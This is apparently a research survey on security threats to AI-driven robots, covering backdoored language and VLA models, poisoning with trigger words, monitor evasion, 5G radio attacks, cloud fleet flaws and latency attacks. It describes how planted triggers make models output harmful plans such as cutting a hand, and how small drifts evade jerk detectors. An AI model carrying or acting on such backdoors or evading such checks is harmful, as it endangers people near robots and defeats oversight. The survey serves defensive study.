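To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds *M* poisoned examples to *N* clean ones, making the poisoned share of the data *M*/(*N* + *M*). Each poisoned example pairs a trigger, such as a word or an object, with the movement the attacker wants. Training reduces the model's errors on both sets at once, so the model learns its normal task as well as the hidden behaviour and can pass ordinary performance tests.

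The best-known demonstration is the knife test in *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), presented at IROS 2026, a large robotics conference. *MuTRAP* attacks robots that use a language model to write plans in words. Developers often leave such a model unchanged on a server and train only a "soft prompt", a small set of numbers placed before each instruction to adapt the model to a task such as kitchen work. The researchers hid a backdoor in the soft prompt, so inspecting the main model would not reveal it. The attacker must either supply the training data or have access to the tuning process, and must later get a trigger word into an instruction.

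Researchers tested a backdoor in seven language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on household tasks. When a trigger word was present, between 97.3% and 100% of the intended harmful steps appeared in the plans. Without a trigger word, the plans were at least 99.4% free of harmful steps. Success at normal tasks in a household simulator was about the same with and without the backdoor. The researchers could also plant 20 different triggers in one model, and the least effective worked 98.1% of the time.

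All these percentages are for written plans. For the physical demonstration, the team used a UR5e arm on a wheeled Segway base, with a toy knife and a toy hand. They asked the robot to serve an apple and added a trigger word. In the resulting plan, the robot puts the apple on a cutting board, picks up the knife and cuts the hand. *Demo Videos of MuTRAP* shows one malicious run and one normal run on the real robot, but the paper gives no success rate for physical runs.

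The test used a robot arm on a base, and the near-100% success rate was for the language models. However, the press article *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) presents the test as a humanoid story and reports that rate across "various robot models". The test did show that a poisoned plan can reach the motors without anything stopping it.

Other backdoors have less obvious triggers. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the robot arm's starting position as the trigger, so there is no strange word or object for a filter to find. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in tests with five VLA models and five real-world tasks.

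*SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) exploits the fact that a robot carries out a whole chunk of actions before it acts on a new image. Many models express each action as a change from the previous position, so small errors in the same direction add up over the chunk. If each of 50 actions is off by 1 millimetre, the arm ends up 5 centimetres off, although no single step looks suspicious. In simulation, the attack succeeded 93.2% of the time with less than 2% of the training data poisoned, and the model still completed 95.3% of its normal tasks.

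A hospital or robot maker that downloads a model will often train it further on its own data. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, designed a backdoor to survive this further training, so users can't rely on training with clean data to remove a backdoor.

### How attacks compare across models and on a real arm

Before *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), most attacks on VLA models had been tested only in simulation and only on OpenVLA, an early open model. *AttackVLA* tested nine attacks on a common set of simulated tasks with OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast, then tried three of the attacks on a real Franka arm running π0-fast, in 200 trials. The table gives average success rates for five of the nine attacks.

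| Attack and intended result | OpenVLA, simulated | SpatialVLA, simulated | π0-fast, simulated | π0-fast, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in the camera's view: task fails | 100% | 55% | 25% | 42.5% |
| Altered image: arm freezes | 95% | 73% | 60% | not tested |
| Altered instruction: arm freezes | 79% | 7% | 0% | not tested |
| Backdoor with a visual trigger: gripper opens | 97% | 74% | 94% | 20% |
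| Backdoor with an object and a phrase: arm carries out a chosen task | 75% | 52% | 48% | 50% |

In simulation, adversarial inputs were much less effective against SpatialVLA and π0-fast than against OpenVLA, but most backdoors still worked. The difference between models may be because newer ones are more robust, or because researchers had tuned the earlier attacks to OpenVLA.

The patch figures may overstate the attack's effect, because the study counts every failed task as a successful attack, including tasks the robot would have failed anyway. In the hardest set of simulated tasks, SpatialVLA models with a dormant backdoor completed only 14% to 23% of tasks, so around 80% of trials would have counted as successful attacks without any attack. On the real arm, 42.5% of trials with the patch failed, but a model with a dormant backdoor failed 40% of the time on the same arm, so the patch may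 have had very little effect.

The last row is more convincing, since an arm is unlikely to carry out the attacker's chosen task by accident. The team poisoned 4% of the training data. In half of the trials with the trigger, the real arm performed the planted action, such as putting a piece of fried chicken on a plate when told to do something else.

Li and colleagues report that attacks succeeded less often on the real arm than in simulation. But for π0-fast, this was true only of the gripper backdoor, whose success rate fell from 94% in simulation to 20% on the real arm. Simulation therefore doesn't reliably overstate or understate the danger, so a manufacturer would have to test its own robot.

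### What researchers have studied, and what they have neglected

Liu and colleagues collected 58 studies of attacks and 61 of defences and recorded which parts of a robot system each one concerns. They counted some studies in several rows.

| Part of the system | Attack studies (of 58) | Defence studies (of 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, microphones and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Movement commands and robot skills | 29 | 46 |
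| Training data and model supply | 16 | 12 |
| User instructions | 15 | 8 |
| Signs and other meaningful objects nearby | 10 | 5 |
| Middleware, networks and cloud services | 6 | 2 |
| Messages from other robots | 4 | 4 |
| Memory, past conversations and retrieved documents | 2 | 2 |

Attack research concentrates on the model's inputs and outputs, while defence research concentrates on the outputs, where a check can catch a bad movement whatever caused it. Little of this research covers memory. A sign carrying a false instruction stops working when someone removes it, but a robot that has stored the instruction as experience may act on it for months.

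The counts reflect how much academic attention attacks receive rather than how dangerous they are. Middleware has few entries mainly because the survey looks for studies involving AI models, but the break-ins in the previous section show how exposed it is. The survey also omits *ANNIE* and *MuTRAP*. According to its tables, roughly 30% of the attack studies included a test on a real robot, a slight undercount because the tables list *AttackVLA* as simulation only.

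The May 2026 survey *Safety in Embodied AI* covers more than 500 papers, including work on ordinary vision and language models. Of the 29 attacks on camera vision in its main table, 20 assume the attacker has full access to the model. The drop from 50% to 10% in *ANNIE* suggests that such attacks would often be less effective without that access. But many robot makers build on open models, whose internals anyone can study. The survey also identifies weaknesses that researchers tend to overlook, including the way robots combine several senses.

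Buyers can't fill these gaps by looking up known flaws, because a robot with no listed vulnerabilities may still follow instructions printed on a flyer. VicOne's chief executive told iThome that there are almost no CVE entries for attacks on sensors, and that AI models have no comparable tracking system.

### Do the defences hold up?

Input checks screen images and instructions for suspicious content before they reach the model, or try to disrupt any trigger by altering them. Li and colleagues tested several of these defences against their own backdoor attack on OpenVLA, which succeeded 75% of the time with no defence. The success rate was 76% when they added random noise to the images, and the same when they made random changes to the instruction. Using a separate language model to judge whether each instruction contained a trigger cut the rate to 55%. Adding a protective sentence before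 every instruction cut it to zero, but the robot then completed none of its normal tasks either.

Those tests favoured the defences, because the trigger phrase was a conspicuous word between asterisks and the attacker did not change it after the judge came into use. Another backdoor in the same study used the ordinary word "carefully", which a judge could hardly treat as suspicious in an instruction to a robot.

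Robust training aims to make the model itself harder to fool, for example by adding attacked images to its training data. It adds little delay once the robot is running. Liu and colleagues point out that developers cannot anticipate every attack, and that customers of a closed model may be unable to retrain it. An attacker can also plan for the retraining, as Zhou's persistent backdoor shows.

Checks on planned actions are the most promising of the three, because they look at what the robot is about to do. Some systems translate safety rules into formal logic and reject any plan that breaks one. The plan in the knife test included an explicit step to cut a hand, so even a simple rule would have caught it. The difficulties begin with less obvious cases:

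- Nobody can write a rule for every harmful action.
- If an attacker has falsified the robot's record of where people and objects are, a correct check will approve a dangerous plan.
- A language model acting as judge may share the planner's weaknesses.
- Many VLA models output only numbers for the joints, with no written plan to inspect.

Because there is little time to check each motor command, the survey suggests fast geometric checks on each movement and slower checks on its meaning.

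None of these results shows how a defence performs against an attacker who studies it and adapts. *AttackVLA* measured defences against a fixed attack, *MuTRAP* tested none, and the August survey gives no figures for adaptive attackers in its 61 defence studies. The only evidence is indirect, and it favours the attacker. Al Nahian's team used several triggers partly because existing detectors look for a single strong one. *SilentDrift* keeps the altered motion mathematically smooth, which would help it evade a check for sudden jerks. Published success rates for defences are therefore best read as upper limits on the protection they give.

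### Is the weakness in the language model, the machine or the link between them?

In a February survey, *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that many failures come from the link between a robot's "brain" and its "body", though researchers tend to blame either a vulnerable brain or a fragile body. They give four reasons. A plan can make sense in words and still be physically dangerous. The same action can be harmless in one situation and harmful in another. Small errors grow as they pass from perception to decision to movement. Steps that are each safe can add up to an unsafe result.

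The knife test is the strongest evidence for blaming the language model, because the plan was already harmful before the arm carried it out. *AttackVLA* also supports this explanation, since its backdoor worked 67% of the time with a trigger phrase alone and only 46% with a trigger object alone. But better language safeguards would not have stopped the attacks in *ANNIE*, which used harmless instructions and succeeded against models with 10 to 100 million parameters, far too small to contain a large language model.

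Flaws in the machine explain the break-ins through Bluetooth and middleware. They also partly explain the attack in *ANNIE*, since the attacker needs access to the images, which the manufacturer can prevent by securing the camera and its connections. They don't explain attacks that use signs or poisoned training data, which reach the model through equipment that is working properly.

*SilentDrift* provides the best evidence that the way a model is connected to a robot arm affects how vulnerable the robot is to attack. The attack's small errors add up because the connection has the robot carry out a whole chunk of relative movements without looking again. Two other studies suggest that the connection matters. Huang and colleagues think Baku was easier to push off course than ACT because of how it scales its movement commands, and Li and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's weakness to how it encodes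 movements. However, the models in both studies also differ in other ways. A proper test would keep the model and the attack the same and change only the connection, which neither study did.

Ma's four reasons explain well how a mistake becomes an injury, and they apply equally to accidents and attacks. They explain less about how an attacker gets in, which varies and may involve any part of the system. A manufacturer needs to know how attackers get in to decide what to secure, and how mistakes become injuries to decide where to put the last barrier. A minimum distance between a knife and a person, enforced outside the model by a sensor the attacker can't reach, could have stopped the arm in both *ANNIE* and the knife test. It would not stop a hospital robot from following a false sign and delivering medicine to the wrong ward.

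## What risks come with mobile networks and other radio links?

A radio link lets someone outside the building interfere with a robot, but the attacks researchers have measured on 5G mostly disconnect devices or reveal their identities. To take control of a robot through the link, an attacker normally needs a second weakness, such as a robot that accepts commands without checking who sent them. The measurements come mainly from phones and simulated factories, so they are better evidence of how 5G connections fail than of how robots respond.

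### The path of a command and a video stream

Suppose the hospital robot gets stuck behind a trolley, and a technician at the manufacturer's support centre takes over by remote control. The robot sends video to the technician, and steering commands return along the same path. *Evaluation of Security-Induced Latency on 5G RAN Interfaces and User Plane Communication* (Michaelides, Lapawa and colleagues, 2026) describes the part of this path inside the mobile network, where an operator may split one base station into parts at different sites. A gateway then passes the traffic to other networks.

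| Stretch | Who controls it | Protection that 5G offers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's computer to its 5G modem | Robot manufacturer | None |
| Modem to base station, by radio | Mobile operator, though anyone nearby can transmit | Encryption and integrity protection, both optional for user data |
| Between the parts of a split base station | Mobile operator, sometimes on rented computers | Optional encrypted tunnel |
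| Base station to gateway | Mobile operator | Optional encrypted tunnel |
| Gateway to the technician's computer | Internet providers, then the manufacturer | None |

No organisation controls the whole path. The mobile operator can secure its own equipment, but it cannot stop a stranger from transmitting on its frequencies, and it does not control the technician's laptop.

### How the SIM and the network authenticate each other

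A SIM contains a secret key, *K*, and the mobile operator that issued the SIM keeps a copy. When the robot's modem registers, the network sends a random number and a check value that only a holder of *K* could have computed. The SIM verifies the check value, then uses *K* and the random number to compute a response, which the network compares with the expected value. Both sides also derive temporary session keys from *K*, which is never sent over the radio link.

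The rules come from 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that writes mobile network specifications. Its *Security requirements and features*, a clause of the main 5G security specification, requires tamper-resistant hardware to hold *K* and run the calculation.

Successful authentication proves that the modem has a valid subscription and that the home operator has authorised the network, but not that the computer behind the modem is the hospital's robot or that the person at the other end is the technician.

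Authentication also comes late when a device connects to a mobile network. Erni, Kotuliak and colleagues (2026) explain in *5Gone* that the device first searches for base stations, reads the settings they broadcast, requests a time to transmit and sends an identifier. The device and the network then authenticate each other and switch on encryption. Until then they share no session keys, so neither can check whether a message is genuine. Most of the measured attacks on 5G exploit this period before authentication.

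### Where 5G's protection ends

Besides encryption, 5G offers integrity protection, which lets the receiver of a message detect changes to it. 3GPP requires it for nearly all signalling, the messages that manage the connection. For user data, which includes the robot's video and commands, modems and base stations must support both encryption and integrity protection, but both are "optional to use". The mobile network controls whether they are switched on, so a robot manufacturer cannot enforce their use from the robot.

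Encryption without integrity protection can let an attacker alter a command without being able to read it. 5G's ciphers combine each message with a stream of secret bits, so changing part of the encrypted message changes the same part of the decrypted message. *Secure Integration of 5G in Industrial Networks* (2024) reports that researchers altered user data sent without integrity protection on 4G networks, and recommends using both encryption and integrity protection for industrial 5G.

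Both protections end at the base station, and the links beyond it need their own protection. An equipment manufacturer told Michaelides and colleagues that the optional controls are typically off in traditional 5G networks because of concerns about bandwidth and bottlenecks. Networks with split base stations almost always use them, because the operator cannot physically guard every site. This is one company's account, but it configures networks for many customers.

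The controls add too little delay to justify leaving them off for a hospital robot. In a laboratory network with a simulated radio link, a round trip between device and gateway took 11 to 12 milliseconds, and full protection added 1 to 1.3 milliseconds. The hospital robot travels about 2 millimetres in that extra time. With a real phone, *Assessing the Latency of Network Layer Security in 5G Networks* (2025) measured about 29 milliseconds both with and without an IPsec tunnel between base station and gateway. The added delay matters more for factory machines that need a response within 1 millisecond.

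Even with every security option on, 5G does not protect traffic between the gateway and the technician, so the robot's own software has to protect video and commands from end to end. It can use TLS, the protocol that secures websites, or IPsec, which protects whole network packets. *Security Implications of 5G Communication in Industrial Systems* (Lenz, Michaelides and colleagues, 2026) suggests both, but cites a finding that only 6.5% of industrial devices use TLS and that 42% of those are misconfigured.

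The protection also has to reject replayed commands and video. An old "move forward" command is still dangerous if someone replays it, and replayed video of an empty corridor could lead the technician to drive the robot into a patient.

### Which threats affect secrecy, control or the connection?

End-to-end protection decides whether several of the threats in this table can reach the motors.

| Threat | Secrecy | Control of the robot | Connection |
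|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | No effect | No effect | Slows or cuts it |
| False base station | Can reveal identity and location | Only if commands lack their own protection | Can cut it |
| Downgrade to weaker service | Can remove identity protection | Only if commands lack their own protection | Slows or cuts it |
| Stolen or cloned SIM | Little effect by itself | Only if the robot obeys any device on its network | Can cost the real robot its service |
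| Badly separated network slices | Can expose unprotected data | Only if commands lack their own protection | Congestion can slow it |
| Exposed operator interface | Can reveal location | No direct control | Can lower its priority |
| Hijacked remote control | Exposes video | Yes | Can shut out the technician |

Encryption also leaves some information visible. *5GDescrambler* (2026) presents a passive receiver that reads a base station's scheduling information even after encryption starts. This information shows when each device, identified by a temporary identifier, sends or receives data. A long burst from the hospital robot might reveal that a technician is watching its video, though not what the video shows.

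### Jamming

A jammer drowns out a radio signal with noise, and its user needs no password or key. A handheld jammer typically transmits 1 watt per frequency band, and one with external power transmits 10 watts or more (Forssell, Björkegren and colleagues, 2026, *Jamming attacks in 5G wireless networks*). Most countries ban jammers, but they are cheap and easy to obtain.

5G can carry low data rates even when noise and interference are more than four times as strong as the signal. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of attacks on remotely operated four-legged robots, cites a result for Wi-Fi at 18 megabits per second, where almost every packet fails once the signal is less than about 2.5 times as strong as the jamming. Wi-Fi seems much more fragile, although the two figures are not directly comparable because slow connections tolerate more noise. The figures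 suggest that a jammed 5G robot might still receive short commands after its technician has lost the video. Forssell and the other authors work for Ericsson, which sells 5G equipment.

In a laboratory test, *CoFacS* (2025) connected the supervisory software of a simulated factory to its controllers over a real 5G link. Switching on a jammer stopped all communication over the link, which left no way to monitor or change production.

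Lenz and colleagues simulated a jammer outside a bottling plant that used 5G at 28 gigahertz, a much higher frequency than most public networks use. The plant's conveyor normally stood still about 55% of the time. Jamming raised this to 80%, because the controllers shut the plant down when messages stopped arriving. The jammer needed about 30 dBm (1 watt) to do this if it aimed its signal, and about 55 dBm (316 watts) if it did not. Aiming therefore cut the required power by a factor of about 316, not by half as stated in the paper, because dBm is a logarithmic scale.

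The network can detect jamming and move traffic to clearer frequencies. Forssell's team gives detection within 500 milliseconds as an example of a strict requirement, but the hospital robot would travel 75 centimetres in that time. The robot therefore has to detect a lost link itself, and how it should respond is a question of physical safety. The quadruped survey warns that losing communication in mid-step can be catastrophic for a legged robot, even if it could survive the same loss while standing. This danger should be smaller if the robot's own computer controls its balance.

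### False base stations and downgrades

A false base station imitates part of a mobile network. It cannot complete 5G authentication without the secret key *K*, but it can exploit the unprotected messages sent before authentication. In *5G-Shark*, Lasierra, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues (2026) tested one on their own devices: six phones and a Quectel modem, a component that manufacturers build into other machines. They excluded one phone that could not use a full 5G network.

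The remaining six devices revealed their permanent subscriber identity on three commercial networks that combine 5G radio with a 4G core, the central part of the network. Only three of the devices, including the modem, could connect to commercial "standalone" networks, which have a 5G core. These three concealed their identity, except when one phone used an old SIM card. On one of the two standalone networks, the researchers first had to weaken the genuine signal, so an attacker might find the test hard to repeat in a hospital.

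Attackers can sometimes track a device even when its identity is concealed. Networks give devices temporary identifiers, and one operator's standalone network issued them in nearly sequential order. Researchers could link 96% of a device's successive registrations on that network, compared with 7% on another operator's network, which assigned identifiers at random. Tracking a robot can reveal its working pattern, and knowing its identity can help an attacker single it out.

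The same tool could force devices onto older networks or deny them service. Erni and colleagues achieved similar results without a false base station, by transmitting over a phone's own signal at slightly higher power. Phones transmit much more weakly than base stations, so this attack takes less power and is harder to detect. The team tested it on seven phone models with chips from three manufacturers, both in a laboratory and, with the operator's permission, on public base stations. The attack could block every new connection to a base station, push phones down to 4G and recognise a phone from a concealed identity captured earlier.

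Other attacks inject false messages before authentication. *SNI5GECT* (Luo, Garbelini and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a tool for this, and The Hacker News (2025) reports success rates of 70–90% against five phones from up to 20 metres away. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, acknowledged the downgrade attack. *Breaking 5G on The Lower Layer* (Shanto, Karim and Bertino, 2026) describes a laboratory attack in which false timing instructions kept phones in a loop of failed connections for as long as the false base station was present.

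When a robot is downgraded from 5G to 4G, its identity is no longer concealed and its data may lose integrity protection. End-to-end encryption still protects its commands, although the slower link may not carry the video. A manufacturer could configure the modem to refuse older networks, but the robot would then have no mobile service where 5G is unavailable.

### SIM cards, slices and operator interfaces

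The tamper-resistant chip makes a SIM hard to clone, but a removable SIM may be easy to steal from a robot parked in a corridor. The thief could put it in another modem and join any network that admits the SIM without further checks. This would put the thief on the same network as the hospital's other machines, though it would not decrypt the robot's commands. Some of the robots in earlier cases accepted commands from anyone on their local network. A technician's stolen password could be worse, because it may give direct control of the robot even when every network protection works as intended.

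A network slice is a virtual network with its own settings on shared equipment. A mobile operator could give the hospital's robots one slice, with reserved capacity, and visitors' phones another. If the operator separates the slices badly, an intruder on one might reach devices on the other or use up the capacity they share. *Integrity Under Siege* (2025) examines a different weakness, in which a rogue base station manipulates which slices devices are assigned. It also warns that such a station can disable a device's mobile connection until someone restarts the device. A phone's owner can do that in seconds, but a robot in a basement corridor at night may have nobody nearby to restart it.

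Mobile operators also offer interfaces that let customers' software use network functions, for example to request a better connection for a fleet of robots. 3GPP requires these interfaces to support encryption, integrity protection and mutual authentication, and requires the network to be able to check whether the software has permission. An attacker with stolen access might locate the robots or lower their network priority, but would still need a way into the control system to steer them.

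### Hijacked remote control

An attacker who intercepts the connection between the robot and the technician can change the commands or the information the technician relies on to give them. According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, false waypoints could send a robot onto difficult ground, and a false battery or heat warning could provoke a rushed retreat. Some attackers would not need to be near the radio link. The survey cites Alias Robotics research that found more than 643 services using DDS middleware exposed to the internet.

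Lenz and colleagues compared such attacks on their simulated bottling plant over cable, good 5G and poor 5G (with heavy interference). They assumed that an intruder was already inside the network and that messages had no end-to-end protection. Altered commands caused four spills over cable, four over good 5G and five over poor 5G. Flooding the network with messages caused a spill only over poor 5G. Each difference is a single spill in one simulated plant, and another result, for injected commands, depended on chance timing.

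The effect on attack detection was clearer. A detector that looks for unusual message timing caught 19 of 20 attacks over both cable and good 5G. Over poor 5G it caught 15 and raised 17 false alarms. When trained on good 5G and then used on poor 5G, it raised alarms almost constantly. An intruder could therefore interfere with the radio link first and then hide an attack among the false alarms.

None of these 5G experiments used a robot. The results for phones should apply fairly well to robots, because a robot's modem follows the same connection procedure and Lasierra's team tested a modem directly. The bottling-plant results apply less well, because a stopped robot poses different dangers from a stopped conveyor.

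### Public 5G, private 5G or Wi-Fi?

A private 5G network serves one organisation, which may run it or hire a contractor to do so. The hospital could also keep its robots on Wi-Fi.

| | Public 5G | Private 5G | Wi-Fi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the security settings | Mobile operator | Hospital or its contractor | Hospital |
| How a device proves its identity | SIM | Usually a SIM | Shared password or individual credentials |
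| Where radio encryption ends | Base station | Base station, often on site | Usually the access point |
| Radio frequencies | Licensed | Usually licensed | Shared with other users |
| Coverage | Can extend beyond the site | The site | The site |

Private standalone 5G gives the hospital the most control over how its robots connect, including the ability to require the optional protections, but it also creates more opportunities for the hospital to make mistakes. Franco-German 5G Ecosystem (2024) assigns the security of private networks to companies' own IT departments, and lists availability, integrity, authentication and confidentiality as targets for testing. A hospital without mobile-network specialists may be safer with well-run Wi-Fi that gives each robot its own credentials and keeps visitors on a separate network.

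Using both Wi-Fi and 5G helps keep a robot connected if either one fails. This redundancy is less useful against a determined attacker, because Forssell and colleagues note that commercial jammers can block Wi-Fi and several generations of mobile network. The second link also adds to the robot's attack surface, as the setup flaws in Bluetooth did.

### Which telecom standards apply, and do they mention robots?

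The main 5G security specification is 3GPP's TS 33.501. ETSI's *Security architecture and procedures for 5G System* (2024) reproduces the version from Release 18, one of 3GPP's periodic sets of specifications. The Release 19 text, 3GPP's *Security architecture and procedures for 5G system* (2026), reached version 19.5.0 in January. A robot's modem has to meet the same rules as a phone. The Release 18 clause on security requirements does not mention robots, and it leaves the decision on protecting user data to the network.

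ITU's X.1048 deals with zero trust, the principle that no device or user should be trusted just for being on a particular network. For the hospital robot, a valid SIM would not by itself entitle anyone to send commands. ITU's *Guidelines for zero trust model and its security capabilities in telecommunication networks* (2024), the work-programme entry for X.1048, records that Study Group 17 "determined" the text on 10 June 2026, meaning that it is ready for consultation with member states but does not yet have final approval. The entry still gave that status on 1 October, and the group's next full meeting is in January 2027. The public summary does not mention robots, and ITU (2026) restricts access to the text itself.

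XSTR.sa-ran is a technical report, so it imposes no requirements. According to ITU's entry for it, *Security Attacks in Radio Access Networks*, the report describes 28 attacks on radio networks and connected devices, with possible countermeasures for each. The entry still lists the report as under study, but ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026) records that the group agreed it in June. The summary comes closest to embodied AI because it mentions autonomous vehicles, telemedicine and automated industry, though not robots.

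Work on 6G security controls has only begun. The new item is listed as X.tsr-6g in the June meeting summary and as X.tsc-6g in the work programme. According to ITU's *Technical security controls for IMT-2030 networks* (2026), it should provide a common security baseline for 6G by September 2030, but its summary does not mention robots. A hospital with its own 5G network can already use Recommendation X.1818, which ITU's *Security controls for operation and maintenance of IMT-2020/5G network systems* (2024) describes as guidance on running standalone 5G securely, including the people and processes involved.

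## What changes when the robot's AI runs on an edge server or in the cloud?

A server gives a robot far more computing power than it could carry, but the robot's reactions then depend on how quickly the server responds. An attacker can make a robot brake too late just by slowing the server. A break-in at the server can also affect many robots at once.

### Why manufacturers move the model off the robot

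VLA models run best on powerful graphics processors (GPUs), which are too heavy, hot and expensive for most robots. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* compares a GPU designed for robots with server GPUs that the robot reaches over Wi-Fi. The servers returned results up to three times faster, including network time. The paper also cites a finding that running the model on board can shorten battery life by up to 45%. Sharing a server among robots also saves money. In the largest test, one server with four GPUs ran eight models for up to 64 robots and met the deadline for 98% of requests, so about 2% of answers can be late even without an attack.

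The November survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) compares OpenVLA, which has about 7 billion parameters, with a 7.4-million-parameter model small enough to react in real time on board. A manufacturer can compress a large model to fit on the robot, run it entirely in the cloud, or divide the work between the two. The survey recommends choosing separately for each function, according to how fast it has to respond. A round trip to the cloud averages about 100 milliseconds and sometimes takes much longer. That is too slow for fast control loops, which need an answer within tens of milliseconds, but planning can take seconds.

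In a common arrangement, the robot keeps motor control and obstacle detection, an edge server runs the VLA model, and the cloud handles training, updates and fleet management. A manufacturer can also split the model itself. In *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026), a large model in the cloud turns images and the instruction into a compact plan. A smaller network near the robot combines the latest plan it has with the current camera image, without waiting for the cloud. *Modeling and Validation of Quality of Control for Edge-Offloaded Collaborative Navigation* (2026) tests a design that leaves less to the robot, in which the edge server computes the robot's speed commands as well as its route.

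### What each arrangement exposes

| Where the model runs | Data that leaves the robot | Location of the model's weights | Robots one intruder might reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the robot | Status reports and whatever else the manufacturer collects | Every robot sold | One, unless robots share keys |
| Edge server | Camera images, instructions, joint positions | The site's server | All robots at the site |
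| Manufacturer's cloud | The same data, from every site | The data centre | The whole fleet |
| Split between robot and server | Usually still includes images | Both places | As for the server, but the robot can refuse some commands |

Weights are the numbers a model has learned. Someone who steals them can copy the product or prepare adversarial inputs, which worked far more often in *ANNIE* when the attacker knew the model's internals. If the model runs on the robot, anyone who buys the robot may be able to extract the weights. Running the model on a server avoids giving customers a copy, but one successful break-in may expose the weights of every model on that server.

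Encryption between robot and server doesn't help once an intruder controls the server, because false commands then arrive over the genuine, encrypted connection. Shared hardware can give intruders another way in. The efficient server described above saves money by running requests from different robots, and even different models, on the same GPU. If the hospital rents space on such a server, another customer's program may run beside its own.

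### One account, many robots

Fleet-management services let a manufacturer or customer monitor and command many robots from one place. Yarbo's garden robots had such a service, and the company's phone apps contained the same login for all users and robots. According to *CVE-2026-10557* in the US National Vulnerability Database, anyone who extracted this login could read live data from the worldwide fleet and send commands to any robot whose serial number they knew.

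Tenable's *CVE-2026-7368* (2026) records that Yarbo's cloud did not check which robots a user was entitled to control, so even without the shared login, one customer's stolen login could reach every robot. The live data included the robots' serial numbers. CISA's 11 June advisory, *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), warns that attackers could send operational commands to the fleet.

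Pudu Robotics, which makes restaurant and delivery robots, had a similar flaw. BobDaHacker (2025) explains in *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* that the company's cloud checked whether a caller had logged in but not whether the robot was theirs. BobDaHacker says Pudu ignored emails about the flaw until he wrote to the company's largest customers.

In February, Fortune (2026) reported that another researcher, Sammy Azdoufal, had accessed about 7,000 DJI robot vacuums. In October, TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reported that he could also reach what appeared to be Energize Lab's entire active fleet, along with 13 million conversations.

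A manufacturer's remote access carries the same risk. NVD's *CVE-2025-2894* describes an undocumented service on Unitree's Go1 robot dog that gives the manufacturer, and anyone else with the right key, complete control of the robot.

These findings come from researchers rather than criminal attacks, but criminals already steal cloud logins routinely. Fortune cites a report by the security company Thales in which 67% of organisations that had suffered cloud attacks said credential theft was used against their management systems. Part of the danger for a hospital is that many robots could stop at once. Nurses can push one stalled robot out of the way, but they might struggle if every robot stopped in a doorway.

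### How delay lengthens the stopping distance

Suppose a patient steps in front of the hospital robot, and the robot relies on the server to notice. The robot continues at speed *v* during the delay *t*, then brakes with a constant deceleration *a*. It travels a total distance of

*d* = *v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*).

At 1.5 m/s, with braking at 2 m/s², the second term is always 0.56 metres. The delay determines the rest.

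| Delay before braking | Distance travelled |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.56 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.71 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.31 m |
| 1 s | 2.06 m |
| 2 s | 3.56 m |

If the patient is 1 metre away, the robot stops in time only when the delay is below about 0.29 seconds. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, it would hit the patient at about 1.1 m/s. Every image, message and command in this example could be genuine, so checks for altered data would not detect the delay.

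Delay can also make steering unstable. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (Khalil and Kwon, 2026) describes 180 simulated drives in which a remote program steered a car by camera at 30 km/h. The car completed every route with a video delay of 150 milliseconds, but fewer than half at 225 milliseconds. It swung from side to side because the program was correcting position errors that were out of date. Delaying the steering commands as well made failure more likely.

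*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similarly sharp drop in performance in simulated driving. With up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, cars completed at least 91% of routes. At 200 milliseconds, they collided in 83% to 100% of runs. The hospital robot moves at less than a fifth of the speed of Khalil and Kwon's car, so it could probably tolerate longer delays, but its manufacturer would have to find the limit by testing.

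Delay does not cause such a sharp drop in performance in every task. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), people remotely steered a robot that guides instruments through blood vessels. They reached the target in 30 of 32 attempts at one-way delays of both 15 and 300 milliseconds, although errors per attempt rose from 0.56 to 0.84 at the longer delay. The success rate probably held because an operator can pause until the picture catches up, whereas a robot rolling down a corridor keeps moving while it waits.

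### How an attacker can slow a server

A latency attack slows a server with requests that look normal but make the model do an unusually large amount of work, whereas an ordinary denial-of-service attack floods the server with requests. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model's answers may stay correct, so an operator who monitors only accuracy could miss the attack. On a shared server, other customers' requests also have to wait, so an attacker with no access to the hospital robot might delay it by using another program on the same server. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) reports that most attacks on the model itself work poorly against production systems, and focuses instead on the scheduler, the program that decides which request runs next.

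A slower model does not necessarily make the robot late. Let *T* be the normal response time, *D* the deadline and *f* the share of *T* spent in the part under attack. Gu and colleagues calculate that the system misses its deadline only if the attack slows that part by a factor greater than

1 + (*D*/*T* − 1)/*f*.

If the hospital robot normally gets an answer in 100 milliseconds and needs one within 300, an attacker who can slow only the part that takes half that time has to slow it more than fivefold to make the answer late. If the server is already busy and takes 200 milliseconds, the attacker only has to slow that part more than twofold. Spare server capacity is therefore a security measure, and a hospital loses some of it by running as many robots as the server can handle.

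Nobody seems to have demonstrated the whole sequence, from a slowed server to a collision with a real robot. Gu and colleagues reviewed attacks on embodied systems, but only one, against driving models, had a measured slowdown. The others made machines freeze or do the wrong thing. The risk is still worth taking seriously because of the stopping-distance calculation, the simulated driving results and latency attacks on other AI systems.

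### What has to stay on the robot

The robot should not need the server to avoid hurting someone. That means keeping these functions on board:

- motor control and balance;
- detecting nearby people and obstacles, and stopping for them;
- an emergency stop that works without the AI model;
- limits on speed, force and where the robot may go;
- checking the age of each command, and responding when commands stop arriving.

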